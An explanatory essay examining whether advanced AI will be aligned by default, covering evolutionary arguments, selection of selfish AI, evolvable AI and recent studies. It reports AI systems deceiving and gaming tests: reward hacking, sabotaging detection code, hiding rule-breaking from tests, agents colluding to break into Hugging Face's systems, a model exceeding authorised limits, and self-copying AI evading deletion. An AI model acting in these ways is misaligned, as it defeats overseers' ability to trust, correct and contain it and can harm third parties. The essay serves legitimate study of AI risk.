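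For AI, the causes of the decline matter more than its size. Courts, police and trade restrain people who are roughly equal in strength and need one another. A machine might have no reason to fear courts or to trade.

#### Cooperation with the weak

Capable agents can have good reasons to cooperate even if they are selfish. Suppose two agents each earn 3 units a year by cooperating. If one cheats, it earns 5 that year, but the other retaliates and the cheat earns only 1 in every later year. Let *w* be the chance that the relationship continues from one year to the next. Cooperating pays at least as well as cheating when

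3 ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is at least one half. Agents who expect to keep dealing with each other can therefore get along without any kindness.

Now suppose that the victim is too weak to retaliate, so that the cheat earns 4 a year afterwards instead of 1. Cheating then earns more than cooperating, whatever the value of *w*. Powerful AI systems might reliably cooperate with one another and still exploit people, because people could neither punish them nor offer them enough in return.

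Human ethics may have begun with this kind of exchange. *Evolution and Ethics* traces ethics to mutual altruism in tribes of around 50 to 100 people. Cooperation within such groups has often accompanied cruelty to outsiders. Modern societies organise cooperation among millions of strangers, but they also slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year.

Smart's best reply is that moral concern has widened far beyond the tribe. Many people campaign for foreigners they will never meet, and for animals that cannot repay them. Self-interest doesn't fully explain this, so intelligent beings can evidently come to care about the weak. But reformers could appeal to people's inherited emotions, such as pity and parental love. Smart would need to show that machines will have something similar.

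In his 2026 essay, Smart relies partly on a balance of power. He expects millions of personal AI systems, each serving its owner, to resist any central system that tries to take control, and the central systems to help stop malicious personal ones. He says such conflict exists in all living systems and prevents any one entity from dominating an ecosystem. Humans are a counterexample, since they and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues. Even if such a balance held among AI systems, it would protect people only while enough of the powerful ones were on their side.

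### AI as a major evolutionary transition

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, has a different reason for thinking that people and machines belong together. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, he calls AI a major evolutionary transition. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used this term for events such as the origin of complex cells, in which one microbe came to live inside another. In such a transition, things that once reproduced separately combine into something that can reproduce only as a whole. The parts then specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

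Agüera y Arcas extends the list into human history. Farming bound people to their crops and animals, and cities made them depend on strangers. In the Industrial Revolution, people formed a partnership with coal-burning engines that supported far larger populations. He sees AI as the next partnership, between human and electronic minds, and therefore as neither alien to life nor separate from it. In The Trajectory's interview *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, Smart likewise compares the emergence of advanced AI to that of cells or brains.

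This history is encouraging because earlier forms of life often survive a transition. Bacteria still flourish alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside ants. But AI does not yet fit the biologists' definition of a transition, in which the parts form a whole and can reproduce only together. People can reproduce without AI, while AI systems need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. If machines learned to do all this themselves, they would no longer need us, and the definition would still not be met.

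Mitochondria, the descendants of the captured microbes, have a secure place in a complex cell because they supply most of its energy and it would die without them. People have no such security with machines that can build and repair themselves.

Partnership also creates dangers for the partner that relies on it. Agüera y Arcas writes that "dependency is vulnerability". A nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy electronic equipment across the country. In 1924, when only half of American homes had electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe. Today, he thinks, it would quickly cause mass deaths. People who let AI run their farms, hospitals and armies would similarly find it very hard to end the arrangement if it turned out badly.

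### Good for whom?

Agüera y Arcas asks whether the transition will have winners and losers. In a talk, *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he suggested that human cognition might find a new role, as some microbes did when they became mitochondria. Mitochondria have succeeded in number, since a single human cell may contain hundreds. But their ancestors lived independently, and human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own. A comparable change might leave people numerous and well supplied but unable to make important decisions.

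Horses fared worse in the Industrial Revolution. They had worked alongside people in farming, transport and war for thousands of years. The United States had more than 20 million horses in the 1910s but about three million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. The transition to engines succeeded by almost any general measure, but it left most horses without a role.

Smart measures success at the level of the network, writing that "well-built networks, not individuals or even groups, always progress". He says mass extinctions destroyed most species but surprisingly little of life's genetic diversity, and that new forms then appeared quickly. He argues that the fall of Rome similarly ended one set of organisations while knowledge and technology kept advancing elsewhere. The reader replied that conditions in England worsened for many people after the Romans left, and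 that Western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover.

By Smart's standard, a world in which machines replaced people and went on learning could count as progress, though he doesn't expect this to happen. In his 2026 essay, he says that older networks survive when new ones emerge, and that the whole ecosystem benefits. Bacteria did survive the emergence of more complex life, but Neanderthals died out after modern humans spread. In a 2025 contribution, Smart predicted that self-improving AI would be "ethically aligned with us", at least with those of our values that protect and promote sentience and complexity. But if machines had more sentient and complex minds than ours, they might honour those values by caring for their own minds.

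People also disagree about what a good outcome would be, so a prediction that AI will turn out well is incomplete unless it's clear whose values define "well". The biologist Michael Levin, in *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, argues that human values vary too much for AI to share all of them, and that some people will inevitably find any choice of values harmful. He concludes that developers have to choose some values and state them openly, not that all values are equally good.

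### Would greater intelligence bring better values?

Optimists wouldn't need to rely on trends from biology or history if intelligence itself led to good values. Smart's reader recalled a talk by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who thought intelligent beings would tend to think alike because mathematics, logic and physics are the same everywhere. The reader accepted this for some kinds of problem-solving. But people spend much of their time thinking about one another, and physics does little to determine what they should want.

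One could extend McCarthy's idea to values by appealing to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. A sufficiently intelligent machine might then discover that cruelty is wrong, much as it might discover a theorem, and behave accordingly.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) challenges this reasoning with the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A system could be extremely good at all of these and use them to make as many paper clips as possible.

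Bostrom argued that his thesis could hold even if moral realism is true. A machine might know what is right and not care, like a swindler who knows that fraud is wrong. Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it. Even if they are right, the motive might be weak, or engineers might build a powerful planner that makes no moral judgements.

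Even a machine that discovered the correct morality and acted on it might be bad for humans. If that morality required creating as much happiness as possible, the machine might replace people with beings that could be happier on the same resources.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Even though intelligence does not guarantee benign aims, the pressures on developers and their machines might make such aims common. Smart's case therefore has to depend on those pressures.

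### Sharks, dolphins and the limits of convergence

Convergent evolution may suggest which traits such pressures would produce. Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023) begins with sharks and dolphins, whose distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Both came to hunt fish at speed, and the physics of moving through water gave them similar bodies.

Kulveit and Hadshar describe such cases in terms of a basin, an attractor and a selection pressure. Here the attractor is a streamlined body, and the basin is the set of starting points from which the pressure will bring a lineage to it. Whether a lineage enters the basin is contingent. Sharks and dolphins both had backbones, whereas invertebrates in the same water haven't developed that shape.

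A trait can also be common without being convergent. Many animals have hooves because, according to Kulveit and Hadshar, they inherited them from a common ancestor. Similarly, if several of today's AI systems are polite, this may be because their developers trained them with similar methods on similar human writing, rather than because intelligent machines tend to become polite.

Dolphins and sharks are similar only in traits that life in water favors. Selection for those traits gave them the same body shape, but they treat others very differently. A dolphin nurses her calf for a year or more, and other dolphins may help to protect it. Sharks do not care for their young after birth, and sand tiger shark embryos eat their siblings in the womb.

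An accurate picture of the world and the ability to plan might be AI's counterpart to a streamlined body, since they help with almost any task. Concern for people is more like parental care, because many tasks can be done without it. Customers may reward AI systems that behave considerately, but a system that cares about no one can still behave considerately for as long as that is useful.

Kulveit and Hadshar discuss several traits that may have converged in biology, including bodies made of many cells, which have evolved at least 11 times. They probably evolved so often because cells gain by specialising and exchanging what they produce, as people do when they trade. This seems to support Smart's view that cooperation spreads. But individuals gain less from specialising if they can easily increase their own capacity. Unlike a person, who cannot add a second brain, an AI system might be able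 to add more chips, and would then need partners less.

Intelligence has also evolved several times, including in apes, crows, elephants and dolphins, all of them social. One explanation is that animals gain more from understanding rivals and partners than from understanding a fixed environment, so each improvement in one animal's mind favours improvements in the others. That would link intelligence to understanding others, but not necessarily to kindness, because the same understanding helps an animal deceive.

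The essay challenges pessimists just as much. Many arguments for AI risk assume that intelligent systems converge on pursuing goals single-mindedly, or on seeking power and preserving themselves. Kulveit and Hadshar observe that most animals are not strongly goal-directed, and guess that greater consistency often requires more information processing than its benefits justify. Advanced AI may not be the kind of system that converges on these traits, or other pressures may be stronger.

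### Convergence on a bad result

Some people accept that machine life will develop toward a predictable outcome and expect that outcome to be fatal for us. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have developed the substrate-needs argument, which concerns machines that can maintain themselves and make their own parts. Such machines need different conditions from those we need. For example, oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and many steps in chipmaking require extreme heat or toxic chemicals.

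The argument then relies on selection. Machine parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, and parts whose effects help them last or multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. The machines could try to correct harmful changes, but they can detect and control only a small portion of their effects, while selection acts on all of them. Landry and Ellen conclude that, over a long enough time, the machines would make Earth suitable for themselves and uninhabitable for us, however friendly the first ones were.

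The weakest step in the argument is the one from incomplete control to eventual disaster. A ship's crew can usually keep it afloat even though they cannot control most of what the sea does. Machines might likewise need to keep only a few conditions, such as temperature and the composition of the air, within limits that people can survive. They could also use many independent safeguards, so that disaster would require all of them to fail at once.

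Bodies face a similar problem. Selection favours any cell that multiplies faster than its neighbours, which is how cancer starts. Bowhead whales can still control trillions of cells for about two centuries, because they inherited defences from ancestors that survived cancer long enough to breed. The first self-sufficient machines would inherit no such defences, so engineers, or the machines' own foresight, would have to provide them.

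Restraint can also last for cultural reasons. Many Hindus have refused to eat cattle for centuries, although beef is nutritious. Defenders of the substrate-needs argument reply that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, and that cattle need almost the same air, water and temperatures as people. They add that nearly every group of machines would have to show restraint, because any group that did not could keep growing. But that is true only if the restrained majority could not stop such a group.

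Smart and the defenders of this argument agree that selection will eventually matter more than the wishes of the first designers. Smart expects it to favour machines that live well with others, while the defenders expect it to favour machines that take over the environment. Both pressures could be real, so whether the result is good depends on which is stronger in the conditions the machines face.

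### A stage that needs deliberate help

The evolutionary theorist John Stewart also sees a developmental process in the history of life, but he thinks it can now stall. In the Voices with Vervaeke interview *The deep meaning of deep evolution with John Stewart*, he describes how competitors have repeatedly joined into larger cooperative units. The next step would unite the planet under some form of global governance, which would restrain the competition between states that threatens nuclear war. He thinks this step requires people to understand the process and deliberately carry it forward, which he calls "evolutionary activism".

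A critic on the website Integral World doubts that evolution reliably improves things. Drawing on the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, the critic compares evolution to a blind search for higher ground. A climber in fog who only walks uphill may end up on a small hill and never reach the mountain beyond, because the way there leads down first. Evolution can likewise get stuck with an inferior solution. Stewart answers that living things also find better ways to search. People, for instance, can foresee a distant benefit and accept a loss to reach it.

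Foresight makes a good result possible but does not guarantee it. Governments might foresee the benefits of controlling AI together and still fail to agree. So in Stewart's version, whether the next stage goes well depends partly on choice.

Smart's advice is closer to Stewart's than his predictions suggest. In 2021 he compared the approach of postbiological life to a train that people could not stop even if they wanted to. Yet in 2026 he urged readers to support AI companies that are open about their work, to insist on control over their personal AI systems and never to let a single system make a critical decision for them. If the good outcome he predicts depends on people doing these things, readers who relax because of his prediction make that outcome less likely.

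## Does the way AI is selected and trained make misalignment unlikely?

Alignment by default is the claim that advanced AI will probably have acceptable aims without extraordinary effort. Smart bases his version on long-run trends. A more ordinary argument is that customers, companies and regulators keep the AI systems they like and drop the others, and that developers train each system to behave well before they sell it. Critics reply that competition between systems and the training of each one could also produce aims nobody wanted.

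### Competition and selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that evolution will shape AI whatever its first designers intend, and that the most influential systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system last or spread at others' expense, whether or not it is intended. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense, because the cubs' mothers are then ready to mate sooner.

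He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as sufficient for natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI appears to meet all three. Armies, companies and private users want different systems. Developers build new models from old ones, and even when they start from scratch they reuse data and designs that worked before. Popular systems also get copied more.

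These conditions imply that a population will change, but they don't determine the direction. Hendrycks argues that competition does. If one company orders its AI agent never to break the law and a rival orders its agent only to avoid getting caught, the rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. A company whose agent has worked well for months will also be tempted to save money by no longer checking it. One careful developer cannot prevent this, since less careful ones would take its customers.

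Hendrycks notes that the Price equation, which describes how traits change under evolution, doesn't mention genes. Let *z* be how much of some trait a system has, *w* the number of copies it leaves and *w̄* the average number of copies. Then

change in average *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] ÷ *w̄*.

The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers differences between a system and its copies, such as those an engineer introduces by retraining the copies.

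Suppose half of all AI agents break rules when they can get away with it, and each copy of an agent behaves like the original. The future share of rule-breakers then depends on how many copies they leave compared with other agents.

| Copies left by rule-breakers | Share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 55% | 86% | 97% |
| 20% fewer | 44% | 10% | 1% |

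Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but they end up almost opposite. Hendrycks therefore has to show both that AI evolves and that selection favors rule-breaking.

### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad definition to show that AI qualifies, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dogs also meet the broad definition, since they vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and have often killed those that attacked humans.

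Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring inherit features only from their parents, and changes are small and unplanned. In AI, by contrast, companies copy ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, and engineers sometimes redesign a system completely and have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference, especially when people use it to decide which systems to keep.

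They conclude that AI is more like a domesticated species than a wild one. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and feral when they escape that control. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

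Competition might still push developers towards systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers and had to pay damages in lawsuits, and regulators imposed safety standards on every company.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. Airline passengers want to arrive alive, whereas a company might profit from an agent that quietly cheats other people. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and did not make them selfish. But some of the potatoes they bred turned out poisonous. Breeders who don't understand how their selection works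 may avoid selfishness and still produce something dangerous that they did not select for.

A clever system might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich consider this circular as an argument about evolution, because a system needs selfish aims before it has a reason to hide them. For natural selection to explain the deception, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding.

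Their objection is sound about how selfishness originates, but imperfect tests could still let it spread. In the example above, rule-breakers leave 20% more copies than other agents. If developers catch and retrain 30% of the offending copies each round, rule-breaking dies out, because 1.2 × 0.7 is less than 1. But suppose one rule-breaker in a thousand hides its behaviour so well that tests catch only 5% of its copies. These hidden rule-breakers would multiply, because 1.2 × 0.95 is more than 1, and would outnumber the ordinary ones after 23 rounds. Developers could prevent this by improving their tests faster than rule-breakers get better at hiding.

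### AI that evolves

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-developed the theory of major evolutionary transitions, took up the question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They discuss "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

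Engineers already breed AI when they generate many versions of a prompt or model, score them and keep the best. Tierra, an early digital ecosystem, is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some programs evolved into parasites that exploited others, though nobody had designed them to, and parasites of those parasites followed.

Müller and his colleagues argue that current research is moving closer to an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, tests the results and keeps promising ones as parents for the next round. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people still decide what counts as success because they chose the tests. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

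The researchers also object to the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to control a system that can write software, use the internet and persuade people.

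Another objection is that many people with different goals do the selecting. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can then copy and change the model. A company might select for obedience, while the people who modify its model select for the ability to hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still a form of breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single kind of selfish AI. He argues that the harm malicious breeders do comes from human intentions, much as cigarettes became more addictive because tobacco companies wanted to increase their profits. This is a good reason not to call the process blind, but the resulting systems can still harm people.

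#### If AI escapes control

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably reproduce without supervision eventually, either by accident or because someone deliberately releases them. He agrees with Müller and his colleagues that such systems would then be hard to eliminate. Attempts to delete self-copying AI would leave behind the copies best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

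Boudry expects this to lead to an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the programs that remove them have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But self-sufficient machines would not need us the way parasites need their hosts. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he thinks escaped AI would be in a weaker position because it would have to compete with obedient AI of similar ability. His optimism therefore depends on most powerful systems remaining obedient.

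#### The July exchange

In *Reply to Boudry*, which the journal published with a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports their point about rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. Tests also provide little evidence about how a system will behave in situations the testers didn't anticipate.

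Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm.

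In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can be harmful too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca covid vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although covid itself caused many more. But he accepts that a technology capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe might need a stricter rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI.

He also argues that current systems do not have goals as animals do. Animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, whereas a language model has narrow, task-specific targets and does nothing until somebody uses it. When a model appears to deceive people, in his view, it is imitating the human behaviour in its training text, and its own survival is not at stake. This argument counts against the idea that today's models have evolved a will to survive. The distinction matters less to someone whom a model misleads or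 attacks, and it may become less true as companies build agents that pursue a goal for long periods.

#### Who controls reproduction and variation?

Both sides think that people can, in principle, breed AI safely and that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. They disagree about whether people will keep control of which systems get copied and how the copies change. The Price equation has one term for copying and another for changes in the copies. If people decide which systems to copy, they can make the covariance between selfishness and copying negative, so that more selfish systems tend to be copied less. If people decide how each new version differs from the last, they can remove selfish traits that appear anyway. People would lose both kinds of control if AI systems copied themselves and modified the copies.

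Control can also be partial. A company might choose which model to release but let its AI agents write most of the changes, or it might publish a model and lose control of what others do with it. Müller and his colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralised, "absolute and complete", according to their press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot apply such rules without a measurable way to tell when a system is evolvable enough to need them.

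### Did evolution succeed with humans?

People disagree about whether human evolution is a warning that AI may be misaligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet we ended up wanting other things. For example, we like sweet food even when it harms us, and we use contraception. If training works similarly, selecting AI systems for friendly behaviour may give them aims that merely coincided with friendliness during training.

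In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the desire for children doesn't show that evolution succeeded in making us care about our genes. People want family and love, they write, and perhaps to pass on some of their traits, but hardly anyone cares about genes as such. They think most people would accept a technology that replaced their DNA with something that let them live longer in good health. On their account, our motives served our genes only while we lacked better ways to get what we wanted.

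Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks evolution did extremely well by its own standard, because humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by a factor of more than 10,000. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species. He admits to a selection effect, since we would not exist if this had happened to our own ancestors. And if only one species on Earth has ever reached this stage, the absence of ruins is almost no evidence for his view.

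Yudkowsky and Soares would count evolution as successful only if people themselves cared about spreading their genes, whereas Cannell counts it as successful if the genes spread, whatever people care about. Applied to AI, their standard would require machines that want what we want, while Cannell's would require only that machines leave humanity flourishing, even if they wanted something else.

Critics of Cannell also dispute his measure, because natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to rival genes, not genes that increase the total population. In an invented example, animals carrying gene A always have 5% more surviving offspring than those without it, but each carrier uses up resources that everyone needs. Without the gene, the population grows by 10% a generation. When every animal has it, the population shrinks by 5.5% a generation. Gene A succeeds by the critics'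 measure because it spreads, but fails by Cannell's because the population shrinks. Cannell replies that humans are a success so far by any reasonable measure.

The main weakness of this precedent as reassurance is that it may not last. Human intelligence has so far helped genes spread, partly because people still need genes to have children. Contraception has already separated sex from reproduction, and birth rates have fallen well below replacement level in many rich countries. Selection might eventually reverse this decline by favouring people who want larger families, but only if technology leaves it enough generations to work.

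The precedent may also be a poor match for how developers train AI. Evolution selected genes, which build a brain that then learns over a lifetime. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so they directly change the network that learns. They can also notice a bad result, stop and try something else. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, therefore compares training to breeding.

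Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with engineering. In another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they write that developers act like natural selection, because they reward behaviour without knowing what inside the system produces it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that engineers understand the link between a model's weights and its behaviour even less well than biologists understand the link between DNA and behaviour. Yet animal breeders managed to breed sheepdogs without knowing what inside the animals caused their behaviour. Breeding has never made a dog perfectly safe, but people can restrain one that bites because they are cleverer than dogs, an advantage developers may not keep over AI.

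### Counting possible aims

Another argument for expecting misalignment is based on the number of aims an AI system could have. Joe Carlsmith discussed a version of it in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on systems that behave well during training to gain power later. A system with almost any long-term aim might behave well if it knew that its developers would otherwise change it. Since far more of these aims are bad for us than good, and they all produce the same behaviour in training, training may seem likely to produce a bad one.

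Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. For example, a network that has to answer yes or no to each of 1,024 questions might train on 900 of them. There are 2<sup>124</sup> ways to answer the other 124, or about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup>, and only one is entirely correct. Nearly all the rest are little better than tossing a coin. If training picked among them at random, networks would almost always fail on new questions. In practice they often do well, because training favours some solutions over others.

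Knowing that bad aims outnumber good ones is not enough to tell how likely training is to produce a good one. Suppose there are a million bad aims for every good one. If training is equally likely to produce any particular aim, the chance of a good one is about one in a million. If each good aim is ten million times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about 91%.

Defenders of the counting argument say they always meant to give simpler solutions more weight, which would explain why networks learn real patterns. They suspect that many bad aims are as simple as good ones. They may be right, but the argument then depends on which solutions training favours, and counting them adds little. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training selects from many candidates.

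Their reply removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that training produces good aims. A network that learns well learns whatever its training rewards, and developers can reward the wrong thing. For example, if a program checks only whether code passes a test, a system can get a perfect score by cheating on the test.

### What training has produced

Researchers can test some of this directly by training models and observing what they do. Their results bear on three separate questions: whether misalignment occurs, whether developers can correct it, and whether it would be catastrophic.

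Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code containing hidden security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code to teach a class, the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The assistant's apparent dishonesty in the original examples therefore seems to have made the difference.

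This is strong evidence that misalignment can occur and can spread from a narrow task to a model's general behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how often misalignment occurs in ordinary products, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples. The problem was also easy to correct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restored good behaviour in affected models by training them on a few hundred harmless examples.

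*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, came closer to normal training. It examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

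After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A partial correction like this could mislead developers who test only conversations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, reducing the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the cheating continued. Apparently, the model no longer associated cheating with a generally bad character.

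Misalignment can arise from an ordinary mistake in setting up a task, and developers can greatly reduce it once they know the cause. The researchers did not consider these models dangerous, because their misbehaviour was still easy to detect.

### Failures outside experiments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in computer security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test would score them.

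Readers of Boudry's essay cited the attack as evidence against him. It is evidence that misalignment occurs outside experiments designed to produce it, since it shows that AI systems can do serious unauthorised things together without an evolved drive to survive. No long process of selection had given these agents such a drive, and METR's explanation is closer to reward hacking.

The incident gives less reason for optimism about correction than the laboratory studies do. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then contained them. The damage was limited, but more capable agents could do more harm in a week.

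OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is further evidence that misalignment occurs in leading models even after developers have tried to prevent it. It also shows that a company can catch a problem before release. But OpenAI would have to correct the model's behaviour, not just withhold it, to show that the problem can be fixed.

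### Can developers keep up?

Boudry describes such responses as examples of domestication, because companies retrain models that deceive people and select against deception in later releases. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has encouraged better alignment and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Scores would rise if models were becoming better aligned, but also if they were learning to recognise tests, so developers need to compare the scores with behaviour in ordinary use.

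The best recent evidence that developers can correct misalignment comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study. Automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) mitigated all ten of the failures they worked on. If AI can do safety research, the effort available for correcting AI could grow as AI becomes more capable.

Ten successes out of ten are impressive, but even if the ten problems were a random sample of all such problems, the true success rate could be as low as 69%, at the 95% confidence level. Somebody had also already identified all ten problems, so the study is evidence that developers can correct known failures with the help of AI, but not that they will find failures that a system hides, or that a mitigated failure will never return in a more capable model. Developers who rely on automated researchers also need to know that those researchers are not misaligned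 themselves.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document for a model it launched in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This rating is more directly relevant to catastrophe than the experiments are, because it is a judgement about the danger from a leading model in actual use. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a low rating could reflect good aims, limited abilities or effective safeguards. Only good aims would support the view that AI is aligned by default. If the rating depends on the model's limited abilities, Anthropic will need new evidence for each more capable model.
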